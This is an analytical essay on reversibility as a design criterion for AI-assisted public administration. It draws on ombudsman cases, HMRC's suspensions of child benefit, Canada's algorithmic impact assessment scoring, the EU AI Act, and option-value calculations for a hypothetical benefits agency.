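# Reversibility of decisions as a design criterion for AI-assisted administration

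## What it means to undo an administrative decision

A public body makes an administrative decision when it uses its legal powers in a way that affects someone's rights, money or interests, for example by granting housing benefit, refusing a permit or assessing tax. Public bodies now use AI systems to recommend, make and sometimes carry out these decisions. Like officials, these systems make mistakes, and some of those mistakes do damage that can't be corrected later. One possible response is to make reversibility a design criterion, so that an AI system acting for an institution prefers actions that someone can later undo, even when a more drastic action would be quicker or save more money.

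Economists, computer scientists and lawyers have each worked on part of the answer. Economists have studied option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open while more information is on its way. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from rewards, have tried to make machines take this value into account, for instance by deducting reward when a machine changes things that its task did not need (a side-effect penalty). Administrative lawyers ask what an authority owes once a decision has turned out to be wrong. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, for example, compares the duty to give reasons and the available remedies across AI-driven tax assessment, welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The fields need each other's work, since an economist's formula requires some estimate of how much harm an agency can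 repair, and the best evidence on that is in the files of courts and ombudsmen.

AI-assisted administration includes more than fully automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* counts a decision as partly automated when a system gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final choice. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as an administrative decision. A program that only applies an age limit written into a regulation is outside the directive's scope.

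### Annulment, restoration and compensation

Suppose a council stops a tenant's housing benefit by mistake. She misses the rent and her landlord evicts her. Some months later the council admits the error, cancels the decision and pays her the missing money.

Annulment cancels the decision in law, and the council has done that completely. Restoration puts the tenant back in the position she would have been in without the decision. The council has only partly done this, because she has her money but someone else is living in her flat. Compensation is a payment or another benefit in place of what she lost, and the council can offer it for what it cannot restore.

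*Young family left homeless by Haringey benefits blunder*, published by the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman in January 2020, describes how the London borough's council miscalculated a single mother's housing benefit and wrongly told her landlord that she owed more than £8,000. The landlord asked the family, including a disabled child, to leave. The council later recalculated her entitlement and agreed to pay £1,000 for distress, £1,300 for six months in unsuitable accommodation and £500 for storing her belongings. These payments did not replace the family's home, and the ombudsman could only tell the council to keep helping her look for one. The ombudsman's account does not mention AI, but the family's losses would have been the same if a machine had made the miscalculation.

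Repayment can fall short even when the original loss was purely financial. Disability News Service reported the case of Ms U, whose disability benefit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had underpaid. Although the department had already paid her the arrears, the parliamentary ombudsman found an "unremedied" injustice and called for interest on the arrears, plus £7,500 for the effects of going without the money.

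The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, uses "redress" for every way of making good a loss in its handbook on administrative law, *The administration and you*. The term covers both restoring earlier rights and paying for damage that "cannot be directly repaired". But "full redress" covers only damage that can be valued in money, so a person may receive full redress in the legal sense and still be far from her original position.

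### Completeness, time and cost

Reversibility is a matter of degree. It depends on how fully, how quickly and at what cost an institution can undo the effects of a decision. A recent British case provides figures for all three.

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, compared child benefit claims with airline passenger records to find claimants who had moved abroad. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and did so 23,794 times between August and October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). This was data matching rather than AI, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff made the decisions to suspend. It would still count as partial automation under Canada's guide, which lists data matching that informs an officer. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks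 (2026), told Parliament that by late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases and found about 14,400 of the claimants eligible.

On completeness, HMRC did well with the money itself, reinstating the awards and backdating the payments. But it could not undo what claimants went through that autumn. They described to journalists a sudden loss of income, repayment demands and the strain of proving where they lived. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, and it pointed to the low figure when the auditors asked about claimants' experience. That figure is weak evidence of low harm. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show loss or distress, and it named complaints as a main factor in who receives any, so the total may depend more on how many people complained than on how many suffered.

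Time matters because the effects of a decision spread. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Southampton City Council (19 017 103)* (2020), the council had wrongly cancelled a man's housing benefit, his rent went unpaid, and he faced eviction until he paid the arrears and court costs at the last minute. An apology, a refund of £446 in court costs and £250 for his trouble settled the matter. The remedy was cheap because he had kept his home by finding the money himself. A tenant who couldn't find the money could have ended up like the Haringey family.

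HMRC finished 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring payments because it held no data on that. An agency needs to record how long people went without money to know how reversible its decision was.

Undoing a decision takes work from both the agency and the people affected. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls, set up a dedicated telephone team and trained temporary staff in a new check. Many claimants, probably most, received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions. Some had to find bank statements and medical records, and no one has estimated how much time claimants spent.

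Improving reversal on one dimension can also make something else worse. To restore payments faster, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, HMRC may have restored payments to some people who had no right to them.

### What AI changes

AI increases the number of wrongful decisions an institution can make before anyone notices. American states already use AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to the trade press report *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026). A caseworker who misunderstands a rule might get a week's cases wrong before a colleague spots the mistake, while a system that misapplies the same rule could get the whole caseload wrong in an afternoon.

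The errors also resemble one another. HMRC made enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, 744 of whom (90%) were eligible. One reason was that people who flew out of Northern Ireland but came home through Dublin and across the land border appeared in the flight data never to have returned. Human caseworkers would have made mistakes too, but scattered ones. An automated rule can repeat a single mistake for everyone who shares the relevant feature, which is how Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair harmed thousands of people.

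Errors with a shared cause may also have a shared fix. HMRC used a simplified check of payroll records for evidence of work in the UK to reinstate 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. The Council of Europe handbook, writing about penalties, says that when human review finds an algorithm-based decision wrong, there should be a duty to improve or retrain the algorithm so that the error does not recur. This would protect people in future cases, but someone still needs to find those the error has already affected.

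*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of surges in demand on public services as AI makes claims and complaints easier to write. It reports that some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. This both helps and hinders reversibility, because someone with a good case can now put it in proper legal form with almost no effort but will then wait in a longer queue.

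The last change is the use of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as changing a record or sending a letter. An official has a chance to reject a system's mistaken advice before it has any effect, but an agent's mistake may already have taken effect by the time anyone looks. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six German agencies and found that oversight mostly took the form of approvals at set moments, such as the start of a project or the use of a new kind of data, and was not generally continuous afterwards. Agents act far too often for that arrangement, and they connect to databases across departments. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence about public bodies in general, but the problem with working across departments is easy to see.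 If one department's agent alters a record that another department relies on, it may be unclear who has the authority to change it back, or who would notice that it needed changing.

### Decisions, software actions and whole systems

An official who asks whether a decision is reversible usually wants to know whether the agency can put the claimant back where she was. An engineer may be asking only about a single software action. Suppose an agent stops a benefit by changing a field in the case record from "active" to "suspended", and then writes to the claimant's landlord. The agency can restore the field in a second from the record's history, but it cannot unsend the letter. In Haringey, a false statement to a landlord preceded the loss of the home.

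An easily reversed action can carry out a decision that is hard to reverse. Switching a benefit recipient's status back to "active" in March does not pay the rent that was due in January. An engineer may therefore truthfully report that the agent takes only actions with an undo function, while people are losing their homes because of those actions. To judge whether the decisions are reversible, an auditor has to trace their effects on people's lives beyond the database.

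Adopting the system is itself a decision that a public body may want to reverse after some years. By then, experienced caseworkers may have left, those who remain may have lost the habit of judging cases unaided, and a contract may tie the body to its supplier. HMRC had a similar staffing problem on a small scale. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before opening any enquiry, which cleared about one match in eight. Those staff were not available in time for the larger rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. It then had to train them to do a simpler version while thousands of eligible families waited for their money. Automation had not caused the shortage, but an agency that lets its skilled staff go because a system now does their work could face the same difficulty, with fewer people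 left to train replacements.

According to the Council of Europe handbook, an authority that uses a system remains liable for the decisions the system produces, whoever built it. The handbook advises authorities to favour systems they can understand and scrutinise. An authority that cannot get out of its contract with a supplier is in the worst position, because it is liable for a system it can neither repair nor stop using.

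An AI system that works well can be harder to withdraw than one that fails. If it makes only modest, correctable decisions for ten years, staff have little reason to keep up the skills they used before it.

### An agency with 10,000 flags

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system to flag 10,000 claimants who may no longer be eligible. The system is wrong about 30% of them, or 3,000 people, who qualify for the full amount they receive. At the start, the agency knows neither the error rate nor which claimants were wrongly flagged.

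The agency could stop all 10,000 payments at once. That would end 7,000 improper payments on the first day, but it would also leave 3,000 eligible people without money they may need for rent. Or it could write to everyone first and keep paying until it has checked the replies. Money would then go out each week to people who should not have it, and the agency might never recover all of it. HMRC chose to suspend first because 61% of the enquiries in its pilot had ended with a finding of ineligibility, which it took as support for immediate suspension.

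An error rate of 30% is low compared with HMRC's results. On the National Audit Office's like-for-like count, 46% of the matches that HMRC investigated in the pilot, and 59% in the rollout, concerned people who proved eligible or whom payroll checks cleared. HMRC attributes the increase to its easier telephone confirmations.

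## Classifying decisions by how far they can be reversed

To choose sensibly between suspending payments and writing to people first, the agency with 10,000 flags needs to judge in advance how much of the damage from a wrongful suspension it could later repair. It has to make this judgement for suspensions as a type of decision. Governments now make similar judgements about AI systems and use them to decide which safeguards to require. Canada's scheme is particularly detailed, and Canadian departments publish their assessments, so outsiders can see how officials use it.

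### Canada's four impact levels

Canadian federal departments follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* when a system makes or supports an administrative decision. The Government of Canada guide to the directive's scope lists estimating the probability of fraud as an example, so the directive would apply to a system that flags possible fraud for a federal agency. It would also apply to a pilot once the outputs affected real people. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive's scope because of its own statute.

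The directive has four impact levels, each described partly by how reversible and lasting its effects usually are. The safeguards become stricter as the level rises. The 2023 text set the main safeguards as follows.

| Level | Typical effects | Peer review before launch | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system | No one |
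| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert | The system | No one |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert | A human only | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human only | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Secretariat has since revised the directive in a fourth review. Its November 2024 proposal, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the link between levels and reversibility and the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It proposed adding approval by an assistant deputy minister at the two lower levels, notice to clients at every level, and a requirement that recourse be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Because these were proposals, a department classifying a system today needs the current appendix. The peer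 review and the extent of human involvement still vary with the level.

Most of these safeguards make a wrong decision less likely, but few make it easier to undo. If an official signs off a deportation that a system recommended, a mistake may be less likely, but the deportation is just as hard to reverse. An agency that wants reversible decisions therefore has to do more than meet the requirements of its level. It can, for example, keep paying while it checks, or hold back a letter to a landlord.

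### How much reversibility counts in the score

A department's score on a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), determines the level; the department does not choose it by comparing the decision with the level descriptions. In the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of that maximum means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of those points takes 15% off its risk score.

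Two of the risk questions directly address reversibility and duration. Under the wording in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments say whether the impacts of the decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. They then choose one of four answers, from brief to perpetual, for how long the impacts could last.

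Published assessments show how many points some of these answers receive. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), covers two tools that sort work permit applications. It gives one point for "reversible" and two for effects lasting some months. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, on a model for unemployment insurance claims, gives one point for "reversible" and one for "brief". Each question has four answers, so the scale probably runs from one point to four. If so, the worst answers to both questions add up to eight points, which is less than 5% of the maximum score and only six points more than the mildest answers.

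An irreversible decision can therefore score low. The unemployment insurance model scored 30 points. If the department had answered "irreversible" and "perpetual" instead, the total would have been about 36, which is 21% of 169 and still Level I. Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needed no peer review, no notice to the people affected and no senior approval.

The result is much the same for a system that gets the worst possible score on all 20 questions in the questionnaire's impact section, which cover rights, health and economic interests as well as reversibility. That section is worth 52 points. The immigration department's tools scored 32 points on the other sections. A system with both scores would have 84 points, or 49.7%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 text, it could decide cases without any human involvement, even though its effects would be the gravest the questionnaire can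 record. Both published assessments used an older version with somewhat different questions, so these totals only illustrate the weights. But in the current version, too, the questions about data carry more points (55) than the questions about impact.

The mitigation discount can lower a system's level. A raw score of 99 is 59% of the maximum and falls in Level III, but a 15% deduction reduces it to 84, which is in Level II. A measure can count toward the discount without making decisions easier to reverse. Employment and Social Development Canada earned two mitigation points for having a recourse process, which might help someone undo a decision, but it also earned one for removing identifying details from personal data, which would not help with that.

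*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) objects that the 80% and 15% figures are "set without any evidence for their value". The question weights also rest on judgement. *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports, from interviews with two officials who oversee the tool, that the Secretariat assigns each question points based on its significance relative to the others. This is a reasonable way to start a scoring system, but it gives no reason to think that 84 points of risk in one system resemble 84 in another.

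The rule for missing information is worse, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. An agency that has never followed up the people it wrongly suspended doesn't know whether they recovered, so it would record the effects as reversible. HMRC, which had no data on how long claimants waited for their money, would likewise have to select the lowest score for how quickly its decisions can be reversed. A cautious rule would treat an unknown effect as difficult to reverse until someone has checked.

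An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page presented reversibility and duration as the criteria that distinguish the impact levels. The current page lists them alongside the system's context and data, which is closer to how the score is calculated. The Secretariat could give the two criteria more weight by assigning at least Level III to any system able to cause irreversible damage to someone's home, health or legal status, whatever its total score. However, departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and this rule would give them a stronger reason to tick "likely reversible".

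### What departments call reversible

The immigration department answered "reversible" on the grounds that refused applicants have 90 days to re-apply and can seek judicial review in the Federal Court, and that it approves many people with earlier refusals. These are all ways of getting another decision, but they don't give an applicant back a job that the employer has since offered to someone else. In the terms used for the Haringey tenant, the department showed that annulment was possible but said little about restoration.

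Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) concluded that its tools themselves caused no negative impacts, partly because they could only find applicants eligible and officers made every refusal. This is a good example of reversible design, since an application that the tools couldn't approve went to an officer, as it would have without them.

Sorting can still affect how long people wait, and a favourable decision can't always undo the harm of a delay, as when a visa arrives after the funeral the applicant wanted to attend. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the same department's impact assessment for a different system, which triages visitor visa applications, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. They concluded that the assessment does not adequately capture the effects of waiting and delay. Applicants who post on Reddit are not a representative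 sample, so the study can't establish how common the harm is, but it is enough to show that the assessment left something out.

The unemployment insurance assessment makes a common error by classifying the database entry instead of its consequences for the person. Employment and Social Development Canada had around 300,000 recalculations to do each year, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the claims with no predicted change. A closed claim is easy to reopen, but where the form required an explanation of why the effects were reversible and brief, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. It gave the same paragraph in answer to the questions on rights and on dignity.

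Later in the form, the department itself identified the worst case as a claimant who qualifies for a higher rate but whom the model places under "no change". Officers will recalculate what the department owes if the claimant enquires, and they check a random sample of the closed claims. But the system was at Level I, where the directive did not require notice, so the claimant may have no reason to enquire. If the sample misses the claim too, the underpayment is reversible only in theory. The department reported that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the closed claims should have gone up.

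An optimistic answer can also place a system at Level I, where it avoids the review that would have caught the error. Outside experts review systems from Level II upwards, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends including people from affected groups in the consultations where possible. Someone who has lived for two months without a benefit would probably have noticed that a paragraph about officers' workload did not answer the question, but nobody has to consult such a person at Level I.

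The 2025 wording of the questionnaire should help. It includes a question on the impact of people being "wrongfully included or overlooked by the system", which describes the underpaid claimant, and another on which groups would be harmed most. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials Kaye interviewed, said that assessments had improved over five years but varied in quality. He and his colleague Dawn Hall thought assessments were better when lawyers and subject experts worked on them with the technical staff.

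### The European Union's stricter definition

The EU's AI Act addresses this error in how it defines "reversible". The act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list already includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, so it very likely covers the agency's system. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add further uses and sets out the factors it must consider. One factor, in Article 7(2)(i), is how easily someone can correct or reverse the system's outcome, given the technical means available. The clause adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible".

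With that addition, if an outcome harms a fundamental right, a supplier can't argue that it is easily reversible because a clerk can restore the record with one click, and a ministry can't argue that it is because a court can annul the decision. The immigration department's reliance on judicial review would therefore not have settled the question for a system that refused people.

The Article 7 test doesn't reliably separate minor harms from serious ones. A payment that arrives a day late and an eviction could both count as not easily reversible, provided each adversely affects a fundamental right. That may be acceptable when the Commission is deciding whether to regulate a whole category of systems, but it doesn't help an agency choose between suspending a payment and writing a letter. Article 7 isn't addressed to agencies, but Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk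 system would affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe the specific risks and what they will do if those risks materialise, but they don't have to rate how reversible the harm would be.

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. A benefits agency that launches a system in 2026 could use it to make a great many decisions over several years before the duties apply.

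The Council of Europe's HUDERIA treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which Article 7 ultimately does not. HUDERIA is a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider how probable a harm is and rate its scale (how serious it is for a person), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its reversibility (how far those people can be returned to their earlier position). The United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights use nearly the same three tests of severity.

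Separate ratings are useful because different harms need different safeguards. If the agency sends 10,000 people an unnecessary request for a document, each person loses little. If it wrongly tells the police that a claimant is a fraudster, only one person is affected, but the damage may be permanent. Combining the ratings into one score could make these errors look alike. The agency can address the first with a better rule about whom to write to, but the second requires a careful check before it shares the information.

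### Six actions the agency might take

The agency's system could recommend or carry out at least six kinds of action against a flagged claimant. The table classifies each by what happens when the flag is wrong. The times are rough estimates for a hypothetical agency, and a real one should use figures from its own records instead.

| Action | What the agency or others can restore | Who has to act | How fast | What remains |
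|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request a document | The case returns to normal once the agency withdraws the request | A caseworker | The same day | The claimant's time and worry, and any fees for obtaining papers |
| Suspend payment | The award and the missed money | A caseworker and the payments team | Days to months | Late rent, borrowing costs, sometimes a lost home |
| Stop payment | The award and the arrears, and perhaps other benefits that depended on it | A reviewing officer or a tribunal | Weeks to a year or more | The same losses as for a suspension, usually larger because they last longer |
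| Register a debt | The balance, and any money already collected | The debt team, and any collector or court involved | Weeks to years | Fees, possessions sold to pay, damage to credit |
| Pass a fraud label to another body | The agency's own record, and those copies that recipients agree to correct | The agency and every recipient | As slow as the slowest recipient | Decisions that others made on the label, and copies nobody traced |
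| Delete a file | The file, while a backup exists | Technical staff | Hours or days, then never | Lost evidence, for the claimant and for anyone investigating the error |

If an agency classified decisions only by whether the database entry could be reversed, suspending a payment, stopping it and registering a debt would all look as harmless as requesting a document, and only a deletion would look dangerous. Engineers who grade an AI agent's software actions on a scale such as R0 to R4 can make the same mistake.

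The same action can also belong in different classes for different people. Suppose one in ten of the 3,000 wrongly flagged claimants can't pay a month's rent without the benefit. Suspending everyone for a month then puts 300 eligible people in arrears, although the other 2,700 could recover fully once the money arrived. Because an average would hide this harm, the agency should class suspension by its effect on the 300, or identify them and treat their cases differently. Identifying them may require sensitive information about people's savings and housing, and the agency would have to decide whether collecting it from everyone is justified.

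A mild action can lead automatically to a severe one, so a sound rule is to class an action by the most severe consequence that can follow without another human decision. If the system stops payment whenever a claimant fails to answer a request within 30 days, the request belongs in the same class as the stop. The claimant may not have answered because the letter went to an old address or because they were in hospital. The agency could move the request to a milder class by having a caseworker try to reach the claimant before payment stops.

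A fraud label is hard to reverse once the agency has shared it, because a housing authority, a bank or the police may copy it into their own records and act on it. Before sharing the label, the agency can make it easier to reverse by keeping a list of recipients and getting them to agree to correct it on request. It can also share less, for instance "enquiry open" instead of "suspected fraud". But it can't restore a job offer that an employer withdrew after a failed background check.

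Deletion needs different treatment, because keeping every record also causes problems. Data protection law often obliges public bodies to delete personal information they no longer need, and an old file of false suspicions can do harm for as long as it exists. But if the agency deletes the reasons for its flags too early, claimants with a right to contest a decision lose the evidence they need, and the agency can no longer find everyone else affected by the same fault. The agency could lock the file against everyday use once the case closes, and delete it when the time for challenges and audits has passed.

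A suspension also does more damage the longer it lasts, so "suspend payment" is too broad for a single entry in the agency's rules. The agency could class suspensions of up to seven days separately from longer ones, and require an official to make a new decision before any suspension continues past seven days.

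## Calculating what it is worth to wait

Once the agency has classed a suspension correctly, it knows how much lasting damage a mistaken one would do. To decide whether to stop the 10,000 payments today or check the flags first, it also needs to know how often the flags are wrong, what would be lost by waiting and how much a check would reveal. Economists studying the natural environment worked out how to combine these quantities in the 1970s.

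### Choosing once or choosing twice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that permanently destroy part of the environment, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, was a redwood forest that an authority could keep for recreation or open to loggers.

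The model has two periods, now and later. If the authority logs now, the forest is gone in both periods, but if it keeps the forest, it can choose again later. It knows what each option is worth now and learns what each will be worth later just before the second choice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, show that an analyst who replaces uncertain future values with their averages and chooses at once leaves out the value of learning before a later choice. Let K be the later value of a kept forest and L the later value of a logged one. An authority that makes the later choice without having learned anything can expect the larger of the two averages, max(E[K], E[L]). An authority that learns the values first can expect the average of whichever turns out larger, E[max(K, L)]. Logging now gives up the difference, which is never negative because an authority that knows the values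 can still make the choice it would have made without them.

The difference can be large even when expected benefits favour development. Fisher and Hanemann made a partly hypothetical calculation for a tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco, home to a wild perennial relative of maize that breeders might use. They put the expected future benefits of developing the tract at $3.111 billion and of preserving it at $0.763 billion, and assumed preservation had only a one-in-four chance of yielding anything. The option value still came to $328 million. A planner should therefore develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that amount, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop for any positive margin.

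### Two option values

Economists use "option value" for several different quantities. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two that matter here by comparing a few expected values. For the benefits agency, they are:

- A, the value of stopping a payment now
- N, the value of never stopping it
- W₀, the value of paying for another month and then deciding with no new information
- W₁, the value of paying for another month and then deciding with new information

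Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value (QOV) is W₁ − W₀, the value of learning, given that the agency waits. The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is max(A, W₁) − max(A, N), the net gain from being able to wait and learn instead of having to choose between now and never. It is named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote a 1994 book on business investment.

Two more differences connect them. The ordinary net present value (NPV) is A − N. What Traeger calls the simple option value (SOV) is W₀ − N, the worth of being able to act later even if one learns nothing. When the NPV is positive,

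DPOV = QOV + SOV − NPV, or zero if that sum is negative.

QOV plus SOV is the full value of waiting compared with never acting, and the formula subtracts the value of acting now. The formula has a floor at zero because nobody has to use an option to wait. If the NPV is negative, nothing is subtracted, because never acting is already better than acting now without more information.

The two values are sometimes confused. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were equivalent, and Mensink and Requate corrected this in 2005. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines QOV as the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or of preserving for ever, whichever is greater. This is the Dixit-Pindyck value, so an official who follows the chapter will calculate that value but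 call it QOV.

### The agency's numbers

Suppose each flagged claimant receives 500 a month and would go on receiving it for 12 months. A flagged claimant has a 0.7 probability of being ineligible. Stopping the payments saves 6,000 if the claimant is ineligible, but if the claimant is eligible it does 3,000 of harm that remains after the agency has reinstated them and paid the arrears. If the agency waits a month, it makes one more payment and spends 50 on a check that settles whether the claimant is eligible.

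- Stop now: 0.7 × 6,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = 3,300
- Wait and check: 0.7 × 5,500 − 50 = 3,800
- Wait without checking, then stop: 0.7 × 5,500 − 0.3 × 3,000 = 2,950
- Never stop: 0

Waiting is better by 500 per flag, or 5 million over 10,000 flags. This 500 is the Dixit-Pindyck value. The quasi-option value, net of the cost of the check, is 3,800 − 2,950 = 850. The simple option value is 2,950 and the NPV is 3,300, so Traeger's relation also gives 850 + 2,950 − 3,300 = 500.

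Traeger points out that acting now is justified only if the NPV exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value (QOV) and the SOV, which here is 3,800. Exceeding the QOV alone is necessary but not sufficient. An official who compared the NPV of 3,300 only with the QOV of 850 might wrongly stop the payments.

An official who has already compared 3,300 with 3,800 doesn't need either option value, as the economist A. Myrick Freeman argues in a passage quoted in the OECD chapter. The option values are more useful for deciding how much to pay for a check. Once the agency has committed to waiting, a check is worth up to 900. Before then it is worth only 550, because a free check would raise the agency's expected result from 3,300 to 3,850. An agency that paid 700 for each check because of the 900 figure would have done better to stop the payments at once. Fisher and Hanemann draw the same distinction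 when they call option value a conditional value of information, and they show that it is never less than the unconditional value.

The comparison reduces to a short rule. If p is the chance that a flag is right and H is the lasting harm of a wrongful stop, the agency should wait when

(1 − p) × H > p × 500 + 50.

The left side is the expected harm that the check avoids, here 900. The right side is the expected overpayment during the month plus the cost of the check, here 400. The remaining 11 months don't affect the comparison, because the agency saves that money whether it stops now or in a month. If a minister cites a full year's savings as a reason to act today, the agency would still save most of that money by waiting.

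With H at 3,000, stopping now is better than waiting only if flags are right more than about 84.3% of the time (2,950 ÷ 3,500). If they were right 61% of the time, the rate HMRC relied on from its pilot, stopping now would be worth 2,490 and waiting 3,305. HMRC's payments and costs were different, so 84.3% is not its threshold, but the example shows that a system can be right more often than not and still be far too inaccurate to act on without a check.

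The result depends heavily on the estimate of lasting harm.

| Lasting harm of a wrongful stop | Stop now | Wait and check | QOV, after the cost of the check | DPOV | Stopping now wins if flags are right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,900 | 3,800 | 250 | 0 | 63.3% |
| 3,000 | 3,300 | 3,800 | 850 | 500 | 84.3% |
| 20,000 | −1,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 97.3% |

If the agency gets better at repair, through faster reinstatement or hardship payments, and cuts the lasting harm to 1,000, it should stop payments at once, because the harm is then below the break-even point of about 1,333. Better repair adds little when the agency has a good check, because the agency could already avoid the harm by waiting. It raises the best available result only from 3,800 to 3,900. Repair is worth much more to an agency that can't check its flags, or that will act immediately regardless of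 the calculation.

Estimating the harm matters more than getting the option theory exactly right. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as the forest's worth to the rest of the world. A benefits agency is probably in the same position. It can do the arithmetic above in an afternoon, but it may need to follow up wrongly suspended claimants for a year to learn whether H is closer to 1,000 or 20,000.

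### Other courses the agency could take

The list above omits the option HMRC took, which was to suspend payments first and then check. If the agency did this and finished checking within a month, the result would be 0.7 × 6,000 − 50 − 0.3 × h, where h is the lasting harm of a month without money. This beats waiting if h is less than about 1,167, so the choice depends on when the 3,000 of harm arises. A tenant with no savings may suffer most of it when the first rent payment bounces, too early for a quick reinstatement to prevent it. For someone with three months' income in the bank, h may be close to zero.

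Each further month of waiting adds 350 in expected overpayments, so the check is worth waiting for only if it takes no longer than about two and a half months.

The agency doesn't know that its flags are right 70% of the time. Suppose it thinks 50% and 90% are equally likely. The average is still 70%, so stopping payments now is still worth 3,300 a flag and waiting is still worth 3,800. But a quick check of a sample of a few hundred cases could show which rate is right. If it is 90%, the agency should stop payments at once, which is worth 5,100 a flag, and if it is 50%, it should check every case, which is worth 2,700. The average of those is 3,900, or 100 more than checking every case whatever the rate. Over 10,000 flags, the sample would be worth up to a million, less its cost, provided the agency could finish it in days and didn't start stopping payments in the meantime.

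### What the figures count

Every payment saved is a gain to the agency, but the gain to society is smaller because a benefit is a transfer. When the agency pays 500 to someone who isn't entitled to it, the treasury is poorer and the claimant is richer, so society as a whole loses less than 500. It still loses something, because raising taxes has a cost and people resent paying for a scheme that doesn't enforce its own rules.

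Suppose each 500 saved counts as a gain of only 100. Stopping now is then worth −60 and waiting is worth 720, and flags would have to be right more than 95% of the time to justify acting at once. The agency's own accounting is therefore biased towards acting too soon. Counting the savings as nothing would also be wrong, because the check would not be worth its cost of 50 and the agency would never enforce its eligibility rules.

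The harm figure has a different problem because, as Sunstein notes, people mean two things by an irreversible loss. Economists mean that it closes off options, which is the idea behind the calculation. Many environmentalists mean that the lost thing, such as a species, is unlike money and has no real substitute. Sunstein doesn't conclude that such things are priceless, since people will give up only so much to save them, but he argues that whoever sets a monetary value should understand what kind of good it stands for.

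This gives the agency a reason not to present the 3,000 on its own in a briefing paper. An official might accept an expected gain of 3,300 per flag and still refuse to push into arrears the 300 eligible claimants who need the benefit to pay their rent.

### When nothing is learned

Waiting has a quasi-option value only if information arrives. The OECD chapter states that if the ignorance can't be resolved, "nothing is to be gained by delay". If the agency's check revealed nothing, waiting for it would be worth 2,900, which is 400 less than stopping now. The agency also learns nothing from a month in which the claimants' replies sit unopened, although it saves the 50.

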